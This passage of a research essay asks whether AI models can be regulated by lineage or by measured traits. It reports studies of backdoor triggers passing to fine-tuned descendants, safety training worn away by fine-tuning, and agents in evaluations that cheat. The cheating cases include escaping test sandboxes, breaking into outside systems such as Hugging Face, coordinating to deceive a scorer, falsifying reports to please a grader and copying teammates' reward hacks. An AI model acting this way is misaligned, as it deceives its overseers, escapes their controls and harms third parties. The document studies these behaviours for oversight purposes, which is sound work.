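A file format that can run hidden code passes from parent to child when a developer saves the fine-tuned model in the same format. Nguyen and colleagues found that 43 of the 419 known derivatives of flagged models, about 10%, were flagged too. For comparison, the database behind the study had scanned 1.4 million repositories by April 2025 and listed 16,977 flagged models in January 2026, or roughly 1%. The true rate for derivatives may be higher. Of the 24 models fine-tuned from the popular mood classifier, only four had moved to a safer format, and most had never been scanned.

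That comparison doesn't prove that the flaws were inherited. A parent and child may both be flagged because their makers used the same software, which saved every model in the same risky format. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that similar failures in several descendants don't establish transmission without records of each model's origin and separate tests of each model. Inheritance also appears to be a minor source of these flaws. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, Nguyen and colleagues found only 57 whose parent was also flagged.

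Flawed files spread much further through use than through descent. The study found flagged models named in over 21,000 places in public code, across 5,040 projects, and developers did not verify a model's origin in any of the usage patterns it extracted. These flaws are easy to check and repair, since the maker of a derivative can see the file's format and convert it.

### Safeguards that fine-tuning weakens

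Safeguards do not reliably pass from a parent model to its descendants, so a regulator cannot test the parent and assume its descendants are safe. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, review experiments in which other researchers removed the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for under $200. In another experiment, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards, though nobody was trying to remove them. Toh and Jain conclude that testing a base model reveals little about its derivatives.

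Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, surveyed about 2,700 published derivatives of four small open models, then chose two families to test, those of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They scored each derivative against the version of its parent that had been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Of the seven Llama derivatives, six scored lower than the parent on safety, by between 1.1 and 14.2 points out of 100, and one scored 6.2 points higher. Of the four Qwen derivatives, two scored lower, by 2.7 and 13.5 points, and two scored higher, by 0.5 and 18.5. The published average for the Llama family is a loss of 4.9 points, but it includes Meta's original model from before instruction training, which is an ancestor rather than a descendant. Without that model, the average loss is 3.1 points.

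Han and Takahashi describe the losses as uneven rather than "a uniform safety collapse", which seems right. The Qwen derivative that gained 18.5 points on safety also did much worse at answering harmless requests, so it may have become less willing or less able to answer anything. One Llama derivative lost only 1.9 points although its maker had deliberately removed its refusals. Either the tests were not very sensitive or the parent had not refused reliably. The researchers chose well-documented models, some intentionally unsafe, so the averages don't describe derivatives in general.

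One plausible reason a safeguard is easier to lose than a planted trigger is that refusal affects how a model responds to a wide range of requests, so training the model to be helpful on a new task can easily weaken it. That training puts no direct pressure on a trigger that never appears in the new data. Attackers also design triggers to survive later fine-tuning, while many developers of safeguards have not tested whether theirs do.

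However, shared descent can help with repairs. Han and Takahashi used each parent model to compute a small correction to the weights, then added it to all of that parent's relatives. This raised safety scores in the Llama family by 8.5 points on average, more than fine-tuning had lowered them. Scores also rose in the Qwen family, but with a sharper trade-off against answering harmless requests.

### What a parent's test result is worth

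A parent's flaw is therefore stronger evidence against its descendants than a parent's good result is in their favour, though how much stronger depends on the hazard. Let s be the chance that a flaw in the parent survives in the child, and n the chance that the child acquires the flaw some other way. Then

chance that the child is flawed if the parent is = s + (1 − s)n

chance that the child is flawed if the parent is not = n

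For refusals, n is large. Three of the eleven derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested lost more than 5 points on safety. If a loss of that size counts as a failure, n is about 0.27, so a child of a parent with good refusals has about a 27% chance of failing. If the parent's refusals are poor and s is, say, 0.9, the child's chance of failing is about 93%.

For a planted trigger, n is probably tiny, since few people plant them. With s at 0.4, as in *MetaBackdoor*, and n at 0.001, a child's chance of having the trigger is about 40% if the parent has it and 0.1% if the parent doesn't. A clean parent would therefore be very reassuring if anyone could be sure it was clean, but a parent that passes ordinary tests may still have a trigger that nobody has found.

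A test showing that the parent lacks a dangerous ability should apply more reliably to its derivatives. Fine-tuning seldom makes a model more capable in general, and all eleven derivatives scored lower than their parents on general knowledge and reasoning. But it can quickly improve a narrow skill. Dubiński and colleagues raised a model's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 97.6% with about 40,000 examples. A regulator could reasonably accept the parent's result for a derivative on an ability such as designing pathogens, provided that the derivative's developer had not trained it on anything close to that subject.

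## Which risky traits appear in unrelated models

A rule based on descent will miss a hazard when it arises in unrelated models. How often this happens depends on the trait, and the evidence is much better for some traits than for others.

### The same wrong answers

The largest studies compare models' mistakes. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the questions that both get wrong are more informative.

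Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
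| Agreement if models picked wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement found | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs that agreed more than random picking would predict | 100% | 97.5% |

They then estimated which factors make two models more likely to agree. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement and having the same architecture added 7.6, slightly more than the 5 or so points added when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Accuracy was the stronger predictor on Helm, where the same difference in accuracy added 13.5 points and a shared developer added only 2.2. The Hugging Face leaderboard probably contains more closely related models, which would explain some of the difference.

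Random picking is a low baseline, though, because on most questions one wrong option is more tempting than the others. If models that err choose the three wrong options 75%, 15% and 10% of the time, two models choosing independently will agree on 59.5% of their shared errors, almost exactly the Helm average. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect. Two perfect models taking a test with a wrong key for 5% of the questions would each score 95% and agree on all their "errors". Such mistakes would also make accurate models look more alike than weak ones. The trend with accuracy is therefore less alarming than it looks, although a wrong option that tempts every model is still a shared weakness.

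Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement beyond chance. They started from an existing formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Two models that are each right half the time would match on 50% by chance and would need to match on 75% to get the same score.

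This version counts two different wrong answers as a match. Goel and colleagues count only identical answers, which changes the expected agreement. For questions with c options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, it becomes

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (c − 1)

On questions with four options, two models that are each right 70% of the time would be expected to agree by chance on 52% of them (0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52). The full measure also replaces each model's single answer with the probabilities it gives to all the options, so two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions get almost the same score as two that lean the same way.

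They applied the measure to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions accounted for little of the rise, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Comparing across developers removes most parent–child pairs, so the result is better evidence of convergence than the raw averages. The measure still assumes that wrong options are equally tempting, so the objection about tempting options and bad answer keys applies here too.

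Shared errors have consequences even when no single error is dangerous. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%. Goel and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers gave higher marks to those that made the same mistakes it did, even after allowing for their accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A regulator that used a single model to screen others would tend to overlook the flaws they shared with the screener.

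*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) classifies models by the correlations between their wrong answers. Like PhyloLM, this method could group models by capability rather than descent, since strong models tend to make similar mistakes even when they come from different developers.

### Similar internal representations

Unrelated models may also come to organise information in similar ways. A model turns each word or picture it processes into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and inputs with similar lists are "close" for that model. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared representation of the world, even if the models have different designs or training data.

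One way to test whether two models represent inputs similarly is to list an input's ten nearest neighbours in each model and count how many appear on both lists. Another is to compare the distances between all pairs of inputs. These methods can give different results, since two models might both place "dog" and "wolf" nearest to "fox" but differ widely in how far they place "fox" from "lorry".

Gröger and colleagues retested the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. For example, researchers often compare many pairs of layers and keep the best match, and larger models have more layers to try. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the data to remove any real correspondence and estimated how high the scores would go by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation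 Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that most of the growth in overall similarity vanished after correcting for chance, but the growth in shared neighbours remained.

Whether models converge on the larger scale is also still an open question. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that the correction itself can remove the growth in overall similarity when researchers apply it to the best-matching layers. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence in general "overwhelming", but also reports that measures of similarity are inconsistent and that nobody agrees on what the models are converging towards.

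Different models can place the same ideas near each other and still use different coordinates. Their agreement about neighbours is therefore consistent with Blank and colleagues' finding that different models represent the same idea with different steering vectors.

For a regulator, similar representations in unrelated models are weak evidence about hazards because they give little reason to expect the same conduct. Two models could both represent a pathogen as close to the disease it causes, yet one might explain how to grow it while the other refused. Similar representations do make it more plausible that unrelated models share knowledge and blind spots, and Kim and colleagues suggest them as a possible explanation for shared errors.

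### Breaking the rules in tests

Evidence about conduct comes mostly from tests in which models work as agents, taking many steps on a computer with little supervision. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute examined cybersecurity tests in which a model had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and the institute counted an attempt as cheating if the model broke the rules or acted outside the task, for example by searching the web for the solution or attacking the software that ran the test.

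All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These rates are minimums because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. OpenAI's models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet, while Anthropic's tended to get around the restrictions on their test environment.

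*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a larger study, found the same behavior in more model families. It tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Without a warning against cheating, all but one of the models cheated, and cheating played a part in 37.1% of the passes. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Strict warnings reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and warnings made four models cheat more.

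Some of this behaviour has affected real companies. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face to find the answers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated used an unapproved bulletin board to exchange more than 70,000 messages about how to deceive the scoring program. By mid-August, Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, counted at least three laboratories with similar problems.

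Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN reported a break-in by a Meta model in August, and The Indian Express reported break-ins by Google's Gemini in September.

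A rule based on descent would have helped little here. A regulator that responded to the July attack by checking every model descended from the OpenAI agents' weights would presumably have checked no models from Anthropic, Meta or Google.

However, we can't tell from these incidents how common the trait is, because nobody has published the number of tests in which it could have appeared. In each case, somebody had told a capable model to break into computers, and the barrier between the test and the outside world had failed or was missing. Part of the similarity in the models' behaviour may therefore come from how companies test them. The same behaviour in ordinary office work would be more worrying, although *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) does describe agents from both companies taking other unauthorised actions in AISI's tests, including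 trying to trick a person into running malicious code.

Cheating also seems to follow a different pattern from shared errors. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal.

### Why separate models might converge

Overlapping training data is the most obvious reason unrelated models share risky traits. Developers collect much of their text from the same public web pages, so a popular misconception or a published method for exploiting a type of software can reach many models with no common ancestor. This overlap is probably why Yax and colleagues' family trees mixed up OPT, Pythia and Falcon.

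Common benchmarks could have a similar effect, because companies that compete on the same tests have reason to train for the same skills, and their models may also learn the same shortcuts. Many cheating models searched for published solutions, which works only because the tasks are well known. But none of these studies varied the benchmarks that developers targeted and measured the result, so this remains a reasonable guess.

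There is more direct evidence about reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt tasks, scores the attempts with a program or another model (the grader), and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the simplest case, suppose a model uses some habit in a share p of its attempts, and the habit earns Δ more reward on average. A small training step of size η changes the log-odds of the habit by about

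η × p(1 − p) × Δ

If a grader has a loophole, Δ is positive for any model that exploits it, whatever its ancestry. Two companies whose graders have similar loopholes will therefore push their models in the same direction. Descent can still affect the same trait, because the speed of the change depends on p, which comes from the starting weights. A model that already tries the loophole in 20% of attempts moves about sixteen times as fast as one that tries it in 1%.

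*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested this kind of pressure by giving models four games with deliberate loopholes, such as a chance to tamper with the reward. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. The starting model also matters. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised from some coding exploits to new ones much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did.

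Reward-seeking is a broader worry than a cheat that works on one coding task. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader rewards and does that, even when its user or developer wants something else. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for how such traits spread. The framework predicts that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

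A calculation (not taken from their framework) shows why. Suppose a developer has enough computation for 10,000 attempts. A trick that works in only one environment earns 5 extra points per attempt there, while reward-seeking earns 1 extra point per attempt everywhere. If all the attempts are in one environment, the trick earns 50,000 points and reward-seeking earns 10,000. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over 100 environments, each with its own trick, each trick earns 500 points while reward-seeking still earns 10,000. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can likewise make reward-seeking dominant, even if it starts out very rare.

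Every leading developer wants its models to handle a wide range of tasks, so if the prediction holds, reward-seeking could appear in all their models without passing from one to another.

Measuring it is difficult because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one may act identically whenever the grader wants good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while users prefer the alternative, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then compared how often the copies used the style:

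grader gap = rate when the grader likes it − rate when the user likes it

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and the developer, and between the grader and an invented EU law.

Researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The preference for the grader over other authorities tended to grow as training continued, while preferences among the other authorities changed little. Later versions were also more likely to break a promise or falsify a report when they believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. In a separate example, a late version answered 4 when asked for a random odd number in a prompt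 containing stray text that indicated a grader rewarded even ones.

The researchers checked the measure on models that Redwood had trained to exploit loopholes. For one based on gpt-oss-120b, the gap on a coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. It rose much less for one based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which had learned the habit less thoroughly.

All the o3 versions came from one run, so this shows that training can increase reward-seeking within a line, but not that separate lines converge on it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports the nearest thing to a test in an unrelated line. It tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This weakens the case for convergence, though Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect.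 Alternatively, o3 may be unusual. Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Anthropic, whose monitor detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, but a model can be aware of its grader without trying to please it.

### Telling convergence from borrowing

Two companies' models may be very similar for reasons other than convergence. One model may have been trained on the other's outputs, or both may have been trained on text from a third. Goel and colleagues compared models only across developers to avoid this problem, but models from different developers can still be related. For example, a comparison that counted NVIDIA and Alibaba as separate developers would treat the Nemotron models built on Qwen weights as independent of Qwen.

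On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of them (99.87%). By comparison, two Llama models with a known family connection agreed on 97%. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models. An undisclosed connection or a mistake in the records seems much more likely than convergence to explain so close a match.

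Models can resemble each other through convergence or copying, and the traits they share can help distinguish the two. Convergence should produce similarity mainly where a common pressure acts. Copying also carries over details that serve no purpose, such as odd phrases, arbitrary preferences and particular wrong answers. For the same reason, DNA that hardly affects how an organism lives is good evidence of ancestry.

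If one model showed a trait before another model's outputs were available, it can't have learned the trait from them. An investigator could also compare early and late versions of the same model. A trait that appears after reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks probably came from that training, whereas one that appears after the developer adds another model's writing to the training data probably came from that writing. Outsiders usually lack the records needed for either check.

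The distinction matters most when a regulator is deciding which models to investigate next. If two models cheat because one learned from the other, the next ones to check are other models that learned from the same teacher model. If they cheat because their graders had similar loopholes, the regulator has reason to check any models with similar training, even if the companies that built them have never shared data.

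### How much of a trait lies between families

One number can summarise how useful descent is for predicting a particular trait: the share of the trait's variance that lies between families. It is calculated as

share = Σ n_f (m_f − m)² / Σ (x_i − m)²

where x_i is a model's score, m is the average of all the scores, m_f is the average for family f, and n_f is the number of models in that family. The bottom line adds up how far the models are from the overall average, and the top line adds up how much of that comes from differences between family averages.

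Suppose one family has two models that score 10 and 12, and another has two that score 30 and 32. The overall average is 21 and the family averages are 11 and 31. Counted once per model, the squared differences between the family averages and the overall average add up to 2 × 10² + 2 × 10² = 400. The squared differences between the individual scores and the overall average add up to 11² + 9² + 9² + 11² = 404. Family therefore accounts for a 0.99 share of the variation, and knowing a model's family is almost as good as testing it. If instead one family had the scores 10 and 32 and the other had 12 and 30, both would average 21, the share would be zero, and knowing a model's family would not help predict its score.

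Small samples inflate the share. Assigning n models to k families at random would give an average share of (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is one third for four models in two families. A share of 0.3 from four such models is therefore no evidence of a family pattern.

AISI's cheating rates give a share of 0.83 if each maker counts as a family. OpenAI's three models average 12.7% and Anthropic's two average 8.5%, and every OpenAI model has a higher rate than either Anthropic model. A family pattern this strong would appear by chance one time in ten, because there are only ten ways to divide five models into groups of three and two, and this one produces the largest share.

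More recent figures suggest the opposite. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. The table gives the rates for eight of the twenty models, including some reported by Faisal and in *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 东方财富网.

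| Maker | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences between makers account for a 0.41 share of the variation, against 0.29 expected by chance. Google's models differ from one another far more than OpenAI's differ from Anthropic's. Leaving out Gemini 3.8 Flash raises the share to 0.55, against 0.33 expected by chance, so this one model strongly affects the result. The individual rates are also uncertain; Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

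Other traits vary much less within Google's newest generation. In Gray Swan's test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in ordinary content, attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, compared with 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that when models couldn't answer a factual question correctly, Argon guessed 4% of the time and Carbon 11%, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Knowing that a model belongs to the Gemini 4 generation would have been a useful clue to these traits, but a rougher one to cheating, since Gemini 4 models' cheating rates ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%.

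All these calculations group models by maker because companies seldom disclose which weights a closed model started from. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon may come from separate pretraining runs, in which case they aren't related by descent. If two models from one maker behave alike, it may be because they share a grader or safety training rather than weights. For a proper estimate, a regulator would need to know each model's parentage and have several models from each family.

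Even a good estimate measures only how models differ, and a hazard can be present in all of them. In AISI's tests, 83% of the variance was between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's. A rule that covered only the OpenAI models, the worse group, would have left out two Claude models that tried to cheat in roughly one run in twelve.

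## What makes a classification stable

A regulator that classifies a model usually wants the classification to last, because companies plan around it and officials use it to file test results and write rules. A model should still leave the dangerous class if its developer really removes a dangerous skill. But if models change class while their danger stays the same, companies can't plan around the rules.

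Four kinds of event can upset a grouping:

- somebody measures the same models in a new way;
- new models appear;
- somebody makes a small change to a model in the group;
- a developer tries to get its model out of the group.

Biologists have thought hard about how new measurements and new species affect a classification, but they have had less reason to consider attempts to escape a category, because animals gain nothing by being reclassified.

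### Agreement between sets of traits

One way to test a grouping is to classify the same things twice, using different evidence each time. A biologist might classify a set of insects by their larvae and again by their adults, then count the groups that appear in both results. Taxonomists call this agreement taxonomic congruence.

Classifying the four invented models by their scores does badly on this test. On cyber and biology scores, P and P1 are the closest pair, and S joins them next. On refusal scores, P, Q and S are identical and P1 is far away. Apart from the set of all four, no group appears in both results. Comparing weights would probably do better. A comparison of only the early layers and then only the late ones should group P with P1 and Q with S both times, unless the distillation had changed Q's weights drastically.

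Biologists never settled their dispute between cladistics and phenetics by comparing the stability of classifications. In 1978 Mary Mickevich reported that cladistic classifications agreed with one another better than phenetic ones did, and other cladists soon found the same. Robert Sokal and other critics objected to how these studies were designed and carried out, and could not confirm the results. Pheneticists had hoped that a classification would stabilize as they added traits, as a sample average approaches the population average. But a sample average stabilizes because the sample comes from a definite population. The set of all possible traits can't serve as that population, because the ugly duckling theorem shows that counting every possible trait would make all pairs equally similar.

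New evidence can also break up an accepted group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how Carl Woese and George Fox compared genes from many microbes without cell nuclei. In 1977 they announced that some were as distantly related to bacteria as animals and plants are. Biologists had to redraw the tree, even though the microbes' ancestry had not changed. A regulator's list of descendants could likewise change if someone discovered that a model had an undisclosed parent.

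### Predicting traits nobody has measured

A group of all models whose names begin with Q would be very stable but nearly useless. A good group should also help people predict traits that nobody has measured, and in 1979 the biologist James Farris argued that clades do this best. According to *Information Content and Most Parsimonious Trees* (Faith, 1983), Farris explicitly defined a classification's information content. He concluded that maximising it requires nested clades from the most parsimonious tree, the one that explains the organisms' traits with the fewest evolutionary changes.

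Roughly, an informative classification lets a biologist describe many organisms briefly. For example, the biologist can record "has mammary glands" once, under mammals, instead of repeating it for every species.

The same count works for AI models. Suppose four models descend from model A and four from model B. All of A's descendants respond to a trigger phrase, and two models in each family are good at hacking. If a regulator groups the models by descent, it needs one entry for the trigger, covering A's family, and four for hacking, one per skilled model. If it groups them by hacking skill, it needs one entry for hacking and four for the trigger. Both schemes take five entries. If all of A's descendants are also vulnerable to a certain jailbreak, the totals become six for descent and nine for hacking skill.

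Whether it is better to classify AI models by descent or by measured traits depends on how many of the traits regulators care about follow ancestry. In biology, most traits do, which helps explain why biologists came to classify organisms by shared ancestry. Related AI models often share planted triggers and vulnerability to the same jailbreaks. They share refusal behavior less reliably, and broad abilities also appear in unrelated models.

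Faith questioned whether Farris's conclusion followed, and considered groups that leave out some of an ancestor's descendants. Mayr and others had claimed that such groups could be more informative than clades. This seems right for some AI traits. If P and all its descendants except P1 refused harmful requests, a classification could record that in one entry for "P's family without P1". Pheneticists also claimed that their groups allowed the most predictions, so all three schools were competing to produce the most informative groups.

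### What holds a group together

The philosopher Richard Boyd tried to explain why some groups support predictions even though their members vary. Anyone who knows that a Manx cat is a cat can predict a great deal about it, even though it has no tail. Boyd proposed that some mechanism keeps a group's traits together. In a species, for example, interbreeding does this by spreading the same genes. He called such groups homeostatic property clusters, after the processes that keep a body's temperature steady.

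Ruth Millikan puts more weight on history. In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999), she argues that members of many useful groups are alike because they were copied from one another or from the same original, or because the same surroundings shaped them. One of her examples is the 1969 Plymouth Valiant, whose cars were built from one plan with the same materials and machines, and so shared faults. The fenders of a Valiant kept outdoors tended to rust while the rest of the body held up, and the ball joints wore out early. A mechanic who had seen a few would know what to check on the others, and recalls rely on the same reasoning.

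In her *Reply to Boyd on "Historical Kinds and the 'Special Sciences'"*, Millikan points out that one can know why a photocopy is like the original without knowing what is on either. Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the parent's weights, so a regulator can expect a derivative to share flaws that nobody has found yet. A list of measured traits does not give as direct a reason to expect this.

On Millikan's account, models without a common ancestor could also form a historical group if they were trained separately on the same web pages, because the same surroundings shaped them. The group would be loose, perhaps like Californians, whom Millikan describes as a very rough historical kind.

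She is more sceptical of groups based only on what their members can do. Fish, penguins and otters swim with similar motions but use different bones and muscles, so the shared motion alone gives no reason to expect other similarities. By the same argument, a class of all models that can hack is a sound basis for rules about hacking but a poor one for predicting the models' other traits.

There is some evidence that a mechanism like Boyd's links abilities. In Ruan and colleagues' analysis, models that did well on one test tended to do well on others, presumably because increasing a model's size or improving its training raises many abilities at once. But this mechanism works mainly while a developer is training a model. After release, a model's derivatives have nothing comparable to interbreeding, which keeps mixing a species' genes. One developer can improve one derivative's programming while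 another developer removes a different derivative's refusals.

Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that the mechanism is not essential, and that a group is useful if its traits are stable enough for the purpose at hand. He distinguishes two kinds of stability. A group has "instance stability" if its members tend to keep their traits. It has "cliquish stability" if finding some of the traits in a member makes the others likely, even if the member soon loses them all. He compares this to a clique of five friends. If you see three of them at the mall, the other two are probably there, though they may all leave in five minutes.

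A regulator needs a model's traits to go together so that it can guess at a hidden flaw from a few known ones, and it needs the model to keep those traits so that it can issue a licence that lasts a year. On Slater's view, the group of traits only has to survive changes that matter for the classification's purpose. A regulator can ignore what would have happened if P's developer had used different data, but it can't ignore new prompts, new tools or fine-tuning, because people make those changes every day.

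### How scores move with the test

A score describes a model together with its prompt, its tools and its computing budget. If a model has a chance p of completing an attack in one attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt on a model has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 5% for one attempt, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100. A rule covering models with at least a 50% chance of success would therefore include or exclude this model depending on how many attempts the tester paid for. Specifying the number of attempts in the rule would make the class stable, but an attacker with more money could make more attempts than the rule specifies.

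Tests also saturate: the best models all score close to the maximum. On the S-shaped curve that Zhou and colleagues fitted, with the steepness k set to 2 for illustration, a model of ability 4 gets 99.8% of questions of difficulty 1 right, and a model of ability 5 gets nearly 100%. On questions of difficulty 4.5, they get 27% and 73% right. Test developers can restore the difference by writing harder questions, but a threshold stated as a percentage then has to change too.

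Models may also behave differently when they detect that somebody is testing them.

Adding a test can reverse a ranking based on averages. If one model leads another by an average of D points over n tests, a new test reverses their order only if the second model outscores the first on it by more than nD points. With a 2-point lead over 8 tests, that margin is 16 points, which is possible if the new test covers a skill the others don't. With 50 tests it is 100 points, which is impossible to exceed on a test scored out of 100. Using more tests therefore makes rankings more stable, but it also makes it harder for a newly discovered danger to affect the result. Separate thresholds for each hazard avoid this problem, because a new biology test doesn't change a model's hacking class.

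New models can also change how existing models are clustered. P and Q are at distance 5, so a rule that linked models within a distance of 3 would keep them apart. But a new model scoring 5 for cyber skill, 5.5 for biology and 9 for refusal would be 2.5 from each, and the rule would link P and Q through it. A fixed threshold avoids this problem because one model's score doesn't affect another's classification. A relative standard, such as the EU's comparison of models with "the most advanced" ones, still has it.

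### Models that change in company

Some traits depend on what other agents are doing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or dishonestly, by writing code that passed the test, which the instructions forbade. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

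When agents based on the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could see one another's earlier submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid varied how many accepted cheats the agents were shown, with 78 agents in each condition.

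| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

Before seeing a cheat, gpt-4.1 had the lowest cheating rate of the three models, at 9%, compared with 17% for gpt-5.6-terra. After seeing one, its rate was 86%, compared with 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Only the second gap is too large to be chance in samples of this size. A regulator that had tested these two models without any cheats in view might reasonably have put them in the same class.

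Among agents with no teammates' work to look at, 4 of 68 cheated. When Vaid added one sentence telling them that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 did. Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, still cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That looks like a stable trait, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model. Vaid also cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

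None of these experiments changed any weights. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but every agent followed the rule on the next. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

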